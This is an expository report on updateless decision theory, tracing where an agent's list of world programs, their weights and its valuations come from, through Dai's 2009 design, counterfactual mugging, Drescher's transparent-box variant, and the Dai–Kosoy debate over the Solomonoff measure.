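# Where an updateless agent's list of world programs comes from

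## What updateless decision theory takes as given

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. A decision theory is a rule for picking an action, given what an agent wants and believes. Under most such rules, an agent that observes something discards the possibilities the observation rules out, then takes the action that looks best in those that remain. A UDT agent does not discard them. It looks for the best policy, a complete plan of responses to everything it might observe, and judges policies by the preferences it started with over all the worlds it considered possible. It follows that policy even after an observation has shown that some of those worlds are not its own.

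Updateless decision theory represents worlds as computer programs. Before an agent using it can decide anything, it needs a list of these programs and preferences about how they run. Dai gave a rule for choosing once the agent has the list, but no method for producing it. Later writers have proposed ways to fill this gap or get around it.

### The 2009 design

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, puts the reader in the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and a bit string, X, which holds all its memories and sensor readings. It must return an output string, Y. The problem is to say what difference it makes whether S, on input X, returns Y or some other string Z.

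Dai first treats programs as purely mathematical objects, whether or not any machine runs them, and leaves physics for later. If a program calls S as a subroutine with input X, how it runs depends on the output Y that S returns. The same holds if the program contains different code that always gives the same output as S, or only the first bit of that output. The choice of Y determines how these programs run, even though no signal passes between them and S. In this setting, a world program is a program that the agent cares about and that may contain the agent's computation in one of these ways.

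S carries a vector, or ordered list, of world programs ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩. Running P1 produces an execution history E1, the full record of what happens in the run; P2 produces E2, and so on. S also carries a utility function U, which assigns a number to each vector of histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩. When an input X arrives, S considers every possible output Y in turn. For each it forms a probability distribution P_Y over vectors of histories, which gives the chance of each combination of histories if S were to return Y. It then computes the expected utility

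EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩),

where the sum runs over all the vectors, and returns the Y with the highest total.

The distribution P_Y comes from a component that Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine". Its probabilities represent logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that follow from what the agent knows but that it has not derived. Chance plays no role, because each world program has a fixed course once S's output is fixed. A perfect reasoner could work out that course, but a real agent cannot. Dai left open how the subroutine works, and he described expected utility as a placeholder until someone finds the right way to handle logical uncertainty.

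S never revises its list. If S notices that a program never calls it with X and does not depend on its output in any other way, it can ignore that program, because no choice of Y would change how the program runs. An agent that updates would instead set the program's probability to zero and rescale the rest.

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister's formal restatement of the theory, lists what someone must specify before the algorithm, S, can run: a sequence of programs, the possible inputs and outputs, a set of histories that each program might produce "so far as the algorithm or its writers know", the utility function, and the mathematical intuition. McAllister does not require S to have the programs' complete source code, only enough knowledge of them to assign probabilities to their histories. The agent can therefore start with an incomplete description of its worlds, but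 it still needs some description.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case for the theory is a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posed in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), some months before Dai's post. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands on one side, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands on the other, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 when asked. You learn of the arrangement after the coin has landed on the losing side, when Omega asks for the money. Paying gains you nothing in the world you are in, but evaluated before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of −$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950.

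Dai wrote the puzzle as a short Python function, P(coin), in which heads is the losing side. The function first sets `AI_balance` to 100. If the coin is heads, it calls S on the input "heads" and subtracts 100 if S answers "give $100". If the coin is tails, it calls a routine to predict what S would answer on "heads", and adds 10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". If the predictor is accurate and utility equals the balance, the sums are as follows.

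| What S returns on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected utility, weights of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The two rows differ by $4,950, Nesov's figure, so S pays. An agent that had updated on seeing heads would compare only the balances after heads, $0 if it pays and $100 if it refuses, and so refuse. The argument also works with an imperfect predictor. Dai requires only that giving the money make a prediction of "give" sufficiently more likely. At these stakes, any increase over one percentage point is enough, since one per cent of $10,000 is $100.

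Dai, not S, set all of this up. He wrote the function P, and in the line that states the AI's goal he put a factor of .5 in front of the utility after heads and another .5 in front of the utility after tails. The function and that line together make up the list. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), a later explanation on the same forum, explicitly states that the decision affects both universes "by assumption" and that they have equal weight "also by assumption".

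This is fair for a puzzle, because whoever poses a puzzle may stipulate its world, but the verdict depends on that stipulation. If the heads run has weight w instead of one half, paying changes expected utility by 10,000 × (1 − w) − 100 × w, which is negative once w exceeds about 0.990. A reader who replied to Nesov changed the list itself by inventing No-mega, a being who pays $10,000 to exactly those who would have refused Omega. If No-mega's world is added to the list with weight p and the original puzzle keeps weight 1 − p, a policy of paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so refusing wins once p exceeds about 0.33. Another reader answered that No-mega should hardly matter, since a being with the opposite habit is about as likely and cancels it out. That seems right as a judgement about weights, but it doesn't follow from anything in UDT.

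### Probabilities as a special case

The mugging calculation uses a probability for each run and a utility for what happens in it. Dai's general form contains neither, only the single function U on whole vectors of histories. The simpler form applies when the agent's preferences about one program are independent of what happens in the others. In that case there are weights p1, p2, … and separate utility functions u1, u2, … such that

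U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) = p1 × u1(E1) + p2 × u2(E2) + …

The expected utility of an output is then a weighted sum of expectations, one per program, so S can consider each program separately. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the two runs are P1 and P2, each has a weight of one half, and the utility in each is the final balance.

Some preferences do not fit the additive formula. Suppose an agent wants civilisation to survive in at least one of two worlds, P1 and P2, and is indifferent to whether it also survives in the other. Its U is 0 if civilisation dies out in both worlds and 1 otherwise. Survival in P2 therefore adds 1 if civilisation has died out in P1, and nothing if it has survived there. The additive formula requires survival in P2 to add the same amount in either case, so no set of weights and per-program utilities can reproduce this U. A probability distribution over worlds therefore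 cannot describe what the agent wants, though Dai's vectors can.

In the additive formula, only the product of weight and utility affects the choice, so doubling every utility in P1 and halving P1's weight leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. The weight can therefore represent either how probable the agent thinks it is that P1 is the real world or how much the agent cares about P1. Most people would want to distinguish the two, but the agent's choices can't show which one the weight represents.

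### Choosing whole policies

In February 2010 Dai changed what S optimises. The original version, now called UDT1, looks for the best output for the one input it has received, which can go wrong when two copies of S receive different inputs and need to coordinate. Suppose a world program runs S twice, once on input 1 and once on input 2. Each run must answer A or B, and each earns $10 only if the two answers differ. The run on input 1 cannot rank A against B without an assumption about the run on input 2, and UDT1 does not guarantee that the two runs make matching assumptions. The revised version, UDT1.1, evaluates every mapping f from inputs to outputs by computing, in McAllister's notation, EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), where M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as in E if the algorithm implemented f. It selects the best mapping and only then looks up the answer for the input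 it received. Two of the four mappings in the example earn $20 in total. Both runs do the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, so they select the same mapping and give different answers. UDT1.1 changes only how S uses its list of programs, and S still takes the list and the utility function as given.

### From the physical universe to a program

Dai's examples are toy programs of about a dozen lines, but an agent in the real world has preferences about the real world. To connect the two, he treats the physical universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine or, to allow for universes that no program could compute, as a mathematical object with S embedded in it. The designer translates preferences about the universe into preferences about the program and builds them into S. If the translation is faithful, S prefers the same output the designer would. "This faithful translation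 is a second major open problem," Dai wrote, the other being logical uncertainty. An agent that does not know which program its universe is needs preferences over all the candidates, and Dai suggested including every mathematical structure by default, which is the most general form of the problem. One reader replied that people act on their preferences without being able to state them in full, so programmers cannot simply type them in, however capable the machine is.

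The missing input has three separable parts, which this report calls membership, weighting and evaluation. Membership is which programs are on the list, such as whether No-mega's world belongs beside Omega's. Weighting is how much each program counts, such as whether the heads run gets 0.5 or 0.995. Evaluation is what the agent values inside each program. This is trivial in Dai's Python function because the valued quantity is a named variable, `AI_balance`. A program that computed the motion of every particle in a universe might well contain banks and money, but it would have no variable called `AI_balance`.

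A proposal can settle some of these and leave the rest untouched, as the universal prior does. This is a weighting that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s as an ideal method of prediction. Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes it as the probability that a universal computer, fed fair coin flips as its program, produces output that begins with a given string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

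Each extra bit of program length halves a program's contribution. Suppose exactly three programs on some machine print a string beginning with 0101, one of them 3 bits long and the other two 5 bits long. Then M(0101) = 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16. If the 3-bit program and one of the 5-bit programs print a 0 next, and the other prints a 1, the predicted probability of a 0 is 5/32 divided by 6/32, or 5/6. On a real universal machine the sum has infinitely many terms, and no algorithm can compute it exactly, though *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes that computable functions can approximate it ever more closely. Applied to world programs, the same rule puts every program on the list and gives each a weight (a 3-bit program counts four times as much as a 5-bit one), but it doesn't determine what is good or bad inside any of them.

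The literature on evaluation mostly developed separately from UDT and uses the word "ontology". An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of things and states that its model uses to describe the world, such as atoms and positions, or quantum fields. Ontology identification is the problem of making a goal refer to the intended things in a world model whose form nobody knows in advance. *Ontology identification*, an entry by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the problem with an agent whose goal is to make diamonds. The agent's best predictive program may well contain a representation of the agent's surroundings, but there is no general rule for getting a count of diamonds from the workings of an arbitrary program.

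An agent that changes its mind about what the world is made of faces a corresponding problem, called an ontological crisis. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. The old goal then assigns no value to the new states until someone, or the agent itself, translates it.

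A UDT agent faces this difficulty earlier. Every world it will ever consider is on its list from the start, so it never swaps one model for another, and U must already cover both the classical and the quantum programs. De Blanc considers such an arrangement, in which a programmer writes a utility function for one ontology they understand and a procedure translates it to all the others before anyone switches the agent on. This is the only arrangement available to UDT, because a program that U does not cover when the agent starts cannot influence what the agent does.

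## Programs written by hand, and what observations can add

The simplest way to obtain a list of world programs is for a person to read a description of the problem and write the code, as Dai did for counterfactual mugging. One difficulty, raised in a LessWrong discussion in February 2010, is that a description may fit several programs, and the agent's choice can depend on which one the person writes.

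### The transparent boxes

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky outlined a rival to UDT in which an agent chooses as though it controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. The discussion began when the computer scientist Gary Drescher criticized that theory in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), using a variant of a puzzle from his book *Good and Real*.

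The original puzzle has two transparent boxes. The small one always holds $1,000. A predictor simulates what the agent would do on seeing $1 million in the large box, and puts the million there only if the simulated agent "one-boxes", which means taking only the large box. Taking both is called "two-boxing". In Drescher's variant, the predictor also computes a very distant digit of pi. As far as the agent can tell, this digit has a one-in-ten chance of being zero. The predictor fills the large box if either the agent would one-box or the digit is zero, but not both.

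An agent that sees the million and intends to take both boxes can therefore infer that the digit is zero. Yudkowsky had told Drescher that a computation D depends on a computation C if supposing some output for C lets the agent infer something new about D's output. By that definition the digit depends on the agent's choice, so an agent that badly wants a zero will take both boxes to get one, even though no choice can change pi. Drescher pointed out that over many trials the digit is zero for a tenth of both one-boxers and two-boxers, but 90 per cent of the one-boxers get the million, compared with only 10 per cent of the two-boxers.

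Dai answered with a world program, P, that represents the agent's strong preference by adding a billion to the payout when the digit is zero. The billion has the same weight of 0.1 in the sums for both policies, so it cancels. The remaining expected payouts are $900,100 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so S one-boxes.

Drescher called this elegant, but thought that setting up the program was the real work. P uses S both in the predictor's simulation and in the agent's choice. Drescher wrote an alternative, P1, in which the predictor simulates S1, a fixed piece of code, and only the agent's choice comes from S. If we leave out the digit of pi and assume that S takes both boxes when the large one is empty, the payouts are as follows.

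| What S does on seeing $1 million | P | P1, if S1 one-boxes | P1, if S1 two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the large box only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In P1, two-boxing never pays less than one-boxing and sometimes pays $1,000 more, so the agent two-boxes. But if S1 and S in fact give the same answer, P and P1 have the same payout, whatever that answer is. The two programs differ only in what would have happened if S had given the other answer.

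P1 is the program for someone who thinks the simulation is over by the time the agent looks into the box, a view some philosophers defend. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), holds that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though almost everyone who reasons this way leaves with only $1,000. Each side can write a program that yields the answer it favors. Drescher worried that UDT "may covertly beg the question". He agreed that P was the right program for this puzzle but wanted to know what principle makes it right.

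A forum member, jimrandomh, replied that the world program is part of the problem statement, not part of its analysis. If two translations of a puzzle give the same output for every combination of inputs, a sound theory will treat them alike. If their outputs differ, the puzzle was underspecified and its author has to say more. On this view, P1 is a different puzzle. If S can differ from S1, Omega has simulated someone else, and if S must equal S1, Omega never asks the player for a decision.

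Another puzzle in the same thread fits this reply. Yudkowsky had imagined being asked to pick red or green after hearing that a simulation of him, given the same information, picked the wrong colour and was shot. Dai and another reader wrote programs for it that differed in the rule Omega followed. If the right colour is random and Omega speaks only when the simulation gets it wrong, the best policy is always to name the same colour, which succeeds whenever that colour is right. If Omega defines whatever the simulation picks as wrong, every policy ends in death. Yudkowsky didn't specify the rule when he first stated the puzzle. He then chose the random-colour rule, which Dai's program follows, while the other reader had modelled the second rule. The two readers agreed once they had cleared this up.

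The transparent boxes are harder to dismiss this way, because everyone agrees about the rules. Drescher answered that the physical structure was fully specified and that the missing part was what would follow from a choice the agent doesn't make, which he said is the main job of a decision theory to work out. I think he is right, though Dai's 2009 design already contains part of an answer. Under that design, code that always gives the same output as S depends on S, whatever its name. If S can tell that S1 is equivalent to it, its mathematical intuition should conclude that S1 would also have two-boxed if S did, so P1 leads to one-boxing after all. P1 leads to two-boxing only if someone tells the mathematical intuition to hold S1 fixed. Part of the dispute is therefore about the mathematical intuition, which Dai left open, rather than about the program.

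### What an observation does

Dai replied to Drescher that nobody would write a separate program for each problem a real AI meets. Instead, the designer would give the AI preferences over all possible world programs, and the AI would work out which ones it is in by checking which programs call it with exactly the memories and sensor readings in its input. In the puzzle, "box contains $1M" stands for a much longer string that includes Omega's explanation of the rules and the AI's reasons for trusting Omega. A program with different rules would usually give the AI a different string.

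Some unrelated programs will supply the same string by accident. Dai's example was a Boltzmann brain, a chance assembly of matter that briefly forms a mind with the same memories. He presumed that such programs have very low weights, an assumption that doesn't come from any observation. Observations also can't distinguish P from P1. When S and S1 give the same answer, the two programs run alike and call S with the same input, so any evidence that fits P also fits P1.

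When the listed programs do supply different inputs, this procedure reproduces ordinary learning. The second example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the ball will be red. It scores the base-2 logarithm of that probability if the ball is red, and the logarithm of one minus it if the ball is white. The world program P(n) is run for every n from 1 to 10! (3,628,800), and each n fixes a different order of draws. Before each draw, P calls S with the list of balls drawn so far, and S aims to maximize the average score over all the runs.

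S's answer to the history "red" affects only the half of the runs that start with a red ball, because P supplies that history only in those runs. The second ball is also red in four ninths of them. A logarithmic score is highest on average when the stated probability equals the true proportion, so the best answer is 4/9. For every history, the same reasoning gives the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. A Bayesian agent gets the same figures by striking out the orders that conflict with what it has seen and counting the rest. S gets them without striking out any orders or changing its weights.

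In Dai's sample run, the first five balls are red, red, white, white and red, and the agent's predictions before each draw are 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429 and 0.5. Its final score is −7.977. Every order of colours gives the same score, because the policy assigns a probability of 1/252 to each of the 252 possible sequences, and the base-2 logarithm of 1/252 is −7.977. An agent that always answered 0.5 would score −10.

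### Two urns on the list

The urn program already specifies how many balls of each colour the urn holds. Suppose the designer is unsure of these numbers and lists two programs, one for an even urn with five red and five white balls and one for a mostly red urn with eight red and two white. After three white balls in a row, S can ignore the program for the mostly red urn, which never produces that history, because S's next prediction can affect only the program for the even urn.

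After a single white ball, both programs still call S, and the best prediction depends on their starting weights, which the white ball does not determine. The prediction is about 0.65 if the programs have equal weight and about 0.57 if the even urn has nine tenths of the weight.

Now suppose that the first six balls are all white, because the real urn holds only white balls. Neither program ever calls S with that history, so every answer has the same expected utility unless some other part of a listed program depends on S's answer. S cannot add a program with an all-white urn, because it never revises its list. A Bayesian agent with the same two hypotheses would have a similar problem, since the draws would rule out both. Listing every program avoids this, but only because the list then includes an all-white urn from the start. The observation just picks out which of the listed programs call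 S with that history.

An agent also can't learn from observations how to evaluate outcomes. Imagine two agents with the same two programs, one of which wants a high score and the other a low one. After seeing five white balls, both can ignore the mostly red urn and conclude that the next ball must be red. The first then states a probability of 1 that it is red, and the second states a probability of 0.

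### Is there a wall around the agent?

In these examples, the program gives S a labelled input and takes back an output, so the agent seems separate from the rest of the world. Yudkowsky later criticized UDT for this, saying that it divides the universe into an environment and an algorithm in a "Cartesian bubble", after Descartes' separation of mind from matter. The version he had seen used a universe program that takes an agent as its argument and computes what happens.

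Dai was puzzled, because he had designed UDT to avoid such a division. He was thinking of AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which exchanges actions and observations with an environment outside itself. Other contributors answered that the world program takes no arguments and is a complete computation that contains the agent. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) likewise describes UDT as control over programs without explicit parameters, and later versions of UDT have the agent search for proofs about these programs.

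The difference matters because a program may take the agent's action as an argument and also contain a predictor that runs the agent's code, so the argument captures only part of the agent's influence. In the 2010 thread, jimrandomh had suggested writing the world program as a function of S, since the player controls S. Whoever writes it that way must first decide which parts of the world count as S, and that decision separates P from P1.

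One contributor explained the argument-free version with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to a fixed rule. A pattern somewhere in the grid works as a computer that runs S. The rule does not refer to S, its inputs or transistors. S has a description of the grid and of its own code, and it tries to work out how the grid would develop if its code implemented different policies. To do so, it must find cells whose states match its input, cells whose states match its output, and a dependence between them that matches the policy. S therefore locates its own hardware during the calculation, without a separate bridge rule. If the grid contains two such computers, S finds both and can coordinate them.

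This answers the charge for the world program, but the contributor who gave the example also pointed out that the designer then has to define utility at the lowest level of the world, in this case over cells. Someone who wants paperclips knows what they look like, but not which arrangements of cells are paperclips. Without the wall, the agent has no privileged stream of observations in which to define the goal, so the designer again faces the full problem of evaluation.

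### What the agent must know about itself

For this to work, S needs a description of itself to look for. It usually gets one through quining, a technique for writing a program that can reproduce its own source code. People have no such access to their own workings, but they can usually find themselves in a rough model of their surroundings. The contributors to the discussion had no mathematical account of how an agent could do that.

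Vanessa Kosoy, in *Identity and quining in UDT* (2015), argued that source code is also the wrong thing to look for. Her example changes Newcomb's problem, the two-box puzzle with an opaque large box. Omega ignores the actual player and fills the large box according to what a UDT agent would do. A UDT agent finds its own code in Omega's simulation, treats the case as the ordinary puzzle, one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. An agent that reasons only about physical effects takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Kosoy proposed that the agent instead identify itself by its precursor, the program that produced it. The agent would ask how the universe would go if the precursor had produced an agent with a different policy.

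One reader objected that Omega can construct a losing problem for any algorithm, so a loss of this kind proves little. Kosoy accepted that no theory wins everywhere, but still hoped for one that is optimal on a reasonable class of problems, such as those in which the payoff depends only on the agent's decisions. Dai worried that an agent with more computing power than its precursor could simulate the precursor and learn what it actually produced. The agent would then have to reason from suppositions it knows to be false. Kosoy suggested limiting that part of the calculation to the precursor's computing power, but said she needed to think more about it.

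A case in Caspar Oesterheld's *Naturalized induction* (2017) shows how much can depend on self-location. Two possible worlds each contain an agent in a room with a button. Pressing it creates 1 unit of utility in the first world and destroys 50 in the second. You know that the agent in the first world is you and that the agent in the second is similar. If the second agent also counts as you, you might be in either world and should not press the button. If it does not, your existence rules out the second world, and you should press it.

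Dai commented that UDT already avoids having to decide which agents count as you. All that matters is whether the second agent's output depends on S's. With equal weights, pressing changes expected utility by −24.5 if the second agent would press too, and by +0.5 if its choice is independent. But if the second agent is merely similar to S, the mathematical intuition subroutine again has to determine whether its output depends on S's.

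S must also hold some description of a world larger than itself. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), point out that an agent cannot store an accurate, detailed model of an environment that contains it, whereas Bayesian reasoning starts from a large collection of complete models. World programs ease this problem somewhat, because a short rule and a simple starting state can generate an enormous history. S could store the rule even if it couldn't work out most of what follows from it. A person writing the list by hand has the same limitation, and could at best hope to write down a rule that generates the world.

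## Every program, weighted by simplicity

An agent can't add a world that its designer left off the list, so one remedy is to leave nothing off. Dai proposed this in the third example of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, suggesting the physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse as the default setting for a general decision theory. In Level IV, the highest of Tegmark's four levels of multiverse, every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically.

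He gave two reasons. First, we can't rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically, and if they do, an agent with a shorter list would neglect real worlds. Second, we may have preferences about mathematical structures themselves. Someone might hope that a certain set of rules gives rise to happy creatures, whether or not any physical universe obeys those rules, and for that person the structure belongs on the list.

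The designer would then have to give the AI preferences over all of mathematics, perhaps as a utility function over statements in a formal set theory. The AI would try to "optimize" mathematics, but it could affect only the structures that depend logically on its decisions. No output of S would change whether 7 is prime, for example. The AI could also take into account only the structures it can reason or form intuitions about.

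Including every program settles, at least in principle, which programs are on the list. In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015), Kosoy found it unclear how to define the collection of all mathematical models. She instead used the set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, because she thought such a sequence could encode any imaginable reality.

Weighting the programs, however, is harder when there are infinitely many. A designer can give two programs a weight of one half each, but can't give infinitely many programs the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. If the weights sum to 1, at most a million programs can have a weight of a millionth or more, so nearly all must have very little weight. The universal prior meets this condition by giving long programs little weight. Countless other weightings also meet it, and the choice between them decides cases such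 as Omega against No-mega, whose worlds are now both on the list.

### What the weights could measure

Dai asked what such weights mean in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (December 2009). He described four interpretations he had considered or held, and found problems with all of them.

| Which worlds are real | What a world's weight measures | Dai's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | Belief that this world is the real one | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would be very lucky to be alive. We know nothing about the process that selects the real world, so we have no basis for the weights. |
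| All of them | Belief that I am in this world | Before I observe anything, I have no reason to favor one world over another, yet the weights can't all be equal. |
| All, to different degrees | How real the world is, or how much "reality fluid" it has | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we know nothing about the process that makes them so. |
| All of them | How much I care about this world | It seems arbitrary which worlds I care about, though perhaps I may have arbitrary values. Otherwise this adds one more hard problem to those we already have about values. |

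Dai thought arbitrariness was the main problem with all four. The weights an agent has before it observes anything should reflect total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. The universal prior, for instance, depends on the choice of universal machine, the computer that runs the programs, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Anyone could work out from the weights which machine they came from, and Dai asked where that information had come from.

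One possible answer is that people never start out ignorant, because evolution has built useful information into their genes. Dai replied that we can trust these inherited weights only to the extent that evolution approximates Bayesian learning, and that this learning would itself have had to start from ignorance.

He therefore leaned towards the view that weights measure how much the agent cares about each world, since arbitrary weights are least of a problem on this view. It also suits UDT, which does not change its weights after an observation. Keeping weight on a world that the evidence has ruled out would be odd if weights were beliefs about which world is real, but it makes sense if they measure care, because finding out that you are not in a world gives you no reason to stop caring about what happens there.

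A reader objected that if only preference determines the weights, people might as well give all the weight to worlds in which everything turns out as they wish. The reader also saw no reason to favor simple worlds over worlds in which people's preferences come true in proportion to how much of their skin they have covered in red body paint. Dai answered that people can't pick their weights in this way, any more than they can improve their lives by declaring every outcome infinitely good. He asked whether the reader, given a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real, would put all their money into lottery tickets. Someone who would carry on much as before already cares more about simple worlds.

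The reader conceded that this was a good point, but still suspected there was a fact about what they would experience next. They had tried wishful thinking when they were younger, and it hadn't worked. A defender of the caring view can accept this memory as evidence. In worlds where wishing works, the person would have a different memory, so those worlds have no bearing on what they should do now.

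### The same choice from different weights

This example shows how belief and care can substitute for each other. Suppose there are two world programs, P1 and P2, and S must return *a* or *b*. Output *a* saves 3 lives in P1 and none in P2, while *b* saves none in P1 and 10 in P2. The three agents below have the same preferences but split them differently between weight and utility.

| Agent | Weights of P1 and P2 | Utility of a life in P1 and in P2 | Expected utility of *a* | Expected utility of *b* |
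|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks P1 more probable and values all lives equally | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 and 1 | 0.8 × 3 × 1 = 2.4 | 0.2 × 10 × 1 = 2.0 |
| Thinks the two equally probable and cares more about P1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 × 3 × 1.6 = 2.4 | 0.5 × 10 × 0.4 = 2.0 |
| Thinks P2 more probable and cares far more about P1 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 4 and 0.25 | 0.2 × 3 × 4 = 2.4 | 0.8 × 10 × 0.25 = 2.0 |

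All three return *a*, and they would agree on any other choice that affects lives in these two programs, because a life always contributes 0.8 in P1 and 0.2 in P2. To work out the weights from an agent's behavior, an observer has to assume something about its utilities, for example that it values a life equally in every world.

The weights in the first row have a ratio of four to one, as the universal prior gives if P1 is 3 bits long and P2 is 5. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, the ratio is one to four, as in the last row. A designer can therefore switch machines without changing the agent's behavior, but only by adjusting the utilities to compensate. If the designer switches machines but keeps the utility of every life at 1, *a* is worth 0.6 and *b* is worth 8, so the agent returns *b*.

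In Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory, agents compare events instead of complete descriptions of worlds. Demski finds in *probability is real and value is complex* that there too, more than one combination of probabilities and utilities can represent the same preferences.

### Dai and Kosoy on the Solomonoff measure

In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Kosoy gave each infinite sequence a utility and averaged the utilities using the universal prior, which she called the Solomonoff measure. She assumed the utilities are bounded so that the average converges. Dai replied that he knew of no strong argument for caring about each part of the multiverse in exactly these proportions. The measure seemed plausible to him in this role only because there were no good alternatives.

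Part of their disagreement was about time. A part of a universe also counts as a universe under Kosoy's approach. For any program that prints a history from the beginning, a slightly longer one runs the same history but starts printing at step n. The extra length is roughly that of the shortest description of n. The number 10^30 has a very short description, but most numbers of that size take about 100 bits to specify. A history that starts at one of those steps can therefore have a weight about 2^100 (roughly 10^30) times smaller than one that starts at exactly step 10^30.

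Kosoy thought some such penalty was necessary because Boltzmann brains in the distant future would otherwise dominate the agent's utility. Dai agreed, but asked why it should be this one. In a universe that lasts forever, he was not sure he should care much more about a distant moment with a short description than about other moments whose distance is of the same order of magnitude.

Kosoy pictured a universal machine that runs on random input and whose outputs are the universes. Easily described stretches of history then turn up more often at the start of an output. Dai had had similar thoughts, but he asked how we know reality is like this and which universal machine is running. He also asked why only the output should count. A machine that prints a stretch of the far future has to compute everything before it. If we care about what happens in that hidden computation, the easily described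 stretch loses most of its advantage.

Kosoy admitted that these questions are much easier to answer if only the product of utility and measure is meaningful. Changing the universal machine then amounts to changing the utility function. If any bounded utility function is allowed, the measure determines only how the product behaves in the limit. But if the utility function must be computable, it can't entirely remove the extra weight on easily described places. This answers the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by moving the arbitrariness into the agent's values, though the designer still has to get the product right.

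For prediction, the choice of machine matters less, because switching machines changes each weight by at most a fixed factor, and enough evidence overcomes any fixed factor. But nobody has unlimited evidence, as David Matolcsi points out in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026). On some convoluted universal machine, "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot in the next room" is a very short program, and someone deciding whether to open the door can't wait for enough evidence to bring the two machines' predictions together. The problem is worse for values. Another reader of Kosoy's post noted that a factor of 2^K leads a predictor into at most K errors, whereas no observation will correct a mistaken utility. The reader was objecting to Kosoy's choice of how to encode universes as sequences. Kosoy replied that this choice matters no more than the choice of universal machine, which is true,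 but the reader's objection applies to the choice of machine as well.

They also disagreed about universes that no program can compute. The Solomonoff measure gives any single uncomputable history zero weight. Dai wanted a measure that gives such histories some weight, and suggested replacing the universal machine with an oracle machine, which can look up answers that no ordinary program can compute. That would cover some further mathematical structures, but he didn't know how to make a UDT agent care about all of them.

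Kosoy thought that a computable agent did not need to consider uncomputable worlds. Suppose we find an alien artifact that seems to be a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. We could check its answers against proofs from the standard axioms of set theory. If they always agreed, Kosoy argued, the simplest hypothesis would be that the artifact gives the answers those axioms can prove. Dai supposed that it also gives sensible answers where the axioms settle nothing, and always within a fixed time. Kosoy said that it might then be using a stronger theory. Dai thought that enough testing could rule out every simple theory, and that the agent should then come to believe the artifact is a halting oracle, unless the agent's designer had given that hypothesis a weight of zero.

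Kosoy then tried a more general argument. Call an infinite sequence testable if some program can read any sequence bit by bit and report probabilities that approach 1 for this sequence and 0 for every other. She stated that every testable sequence is computable. This is because, from some step onwards, the testable sequence is the only one for which the reported probability never drops below one half. A program can therefore find the sequence's opening bits by ruling out every other opening of the same length, since each wrong opening fails this test after finitely many steps, however it continues.

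So no computable test can single out an uncomputable history with growing certainty. Such histories could still exist, and people could still have reason to care about them. Dai's practical worry also remains, that an AI with the Solomonoff measure built in as a fundamental assumption might be unable to reason its way out of it if it proved wrong. He wanted much stronger arguments for the measure before anyone built such an AI. Kosoy replied that some loss is probably inevitable when people who reason without fixed formal assumptions hand control to a machine that has them.

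### Do people care more about simple worlds?

If weights measure care, a designer who uses the universal prior is making a claim about what people value. Scott Garrabrant accepted this claim. He held that every mathematically possible world exists and that none is objectively more real than the others. He weighted worlds by simplicity because he cared more about simple ones, which leads to much the same decisions as believing that simple worlds are more probable.

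Benya (2014), in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, agreed with most of this but doubted that anyone cares about simplicity so strongly. Suppose a voice announces to everyone on Earth that all possible worlds exist and no measure ranks them. If a world is orderly apart from this event, and the event takes 100 extra bits to describe, the universal prior gives that world about 10^−30 of the weight of a fully orderly one. Suppose also that someone keeps investigating whether some worlds are more real than others, and stops only after hearing such a voice. Under the universal prior, this plan is silly, because being right in worlds with so little weight is worth almost nothing. Benya thought the plan was rather good, and concluded that people care less about disorderly worlds, but not by as large a factor as the universal prior implies.

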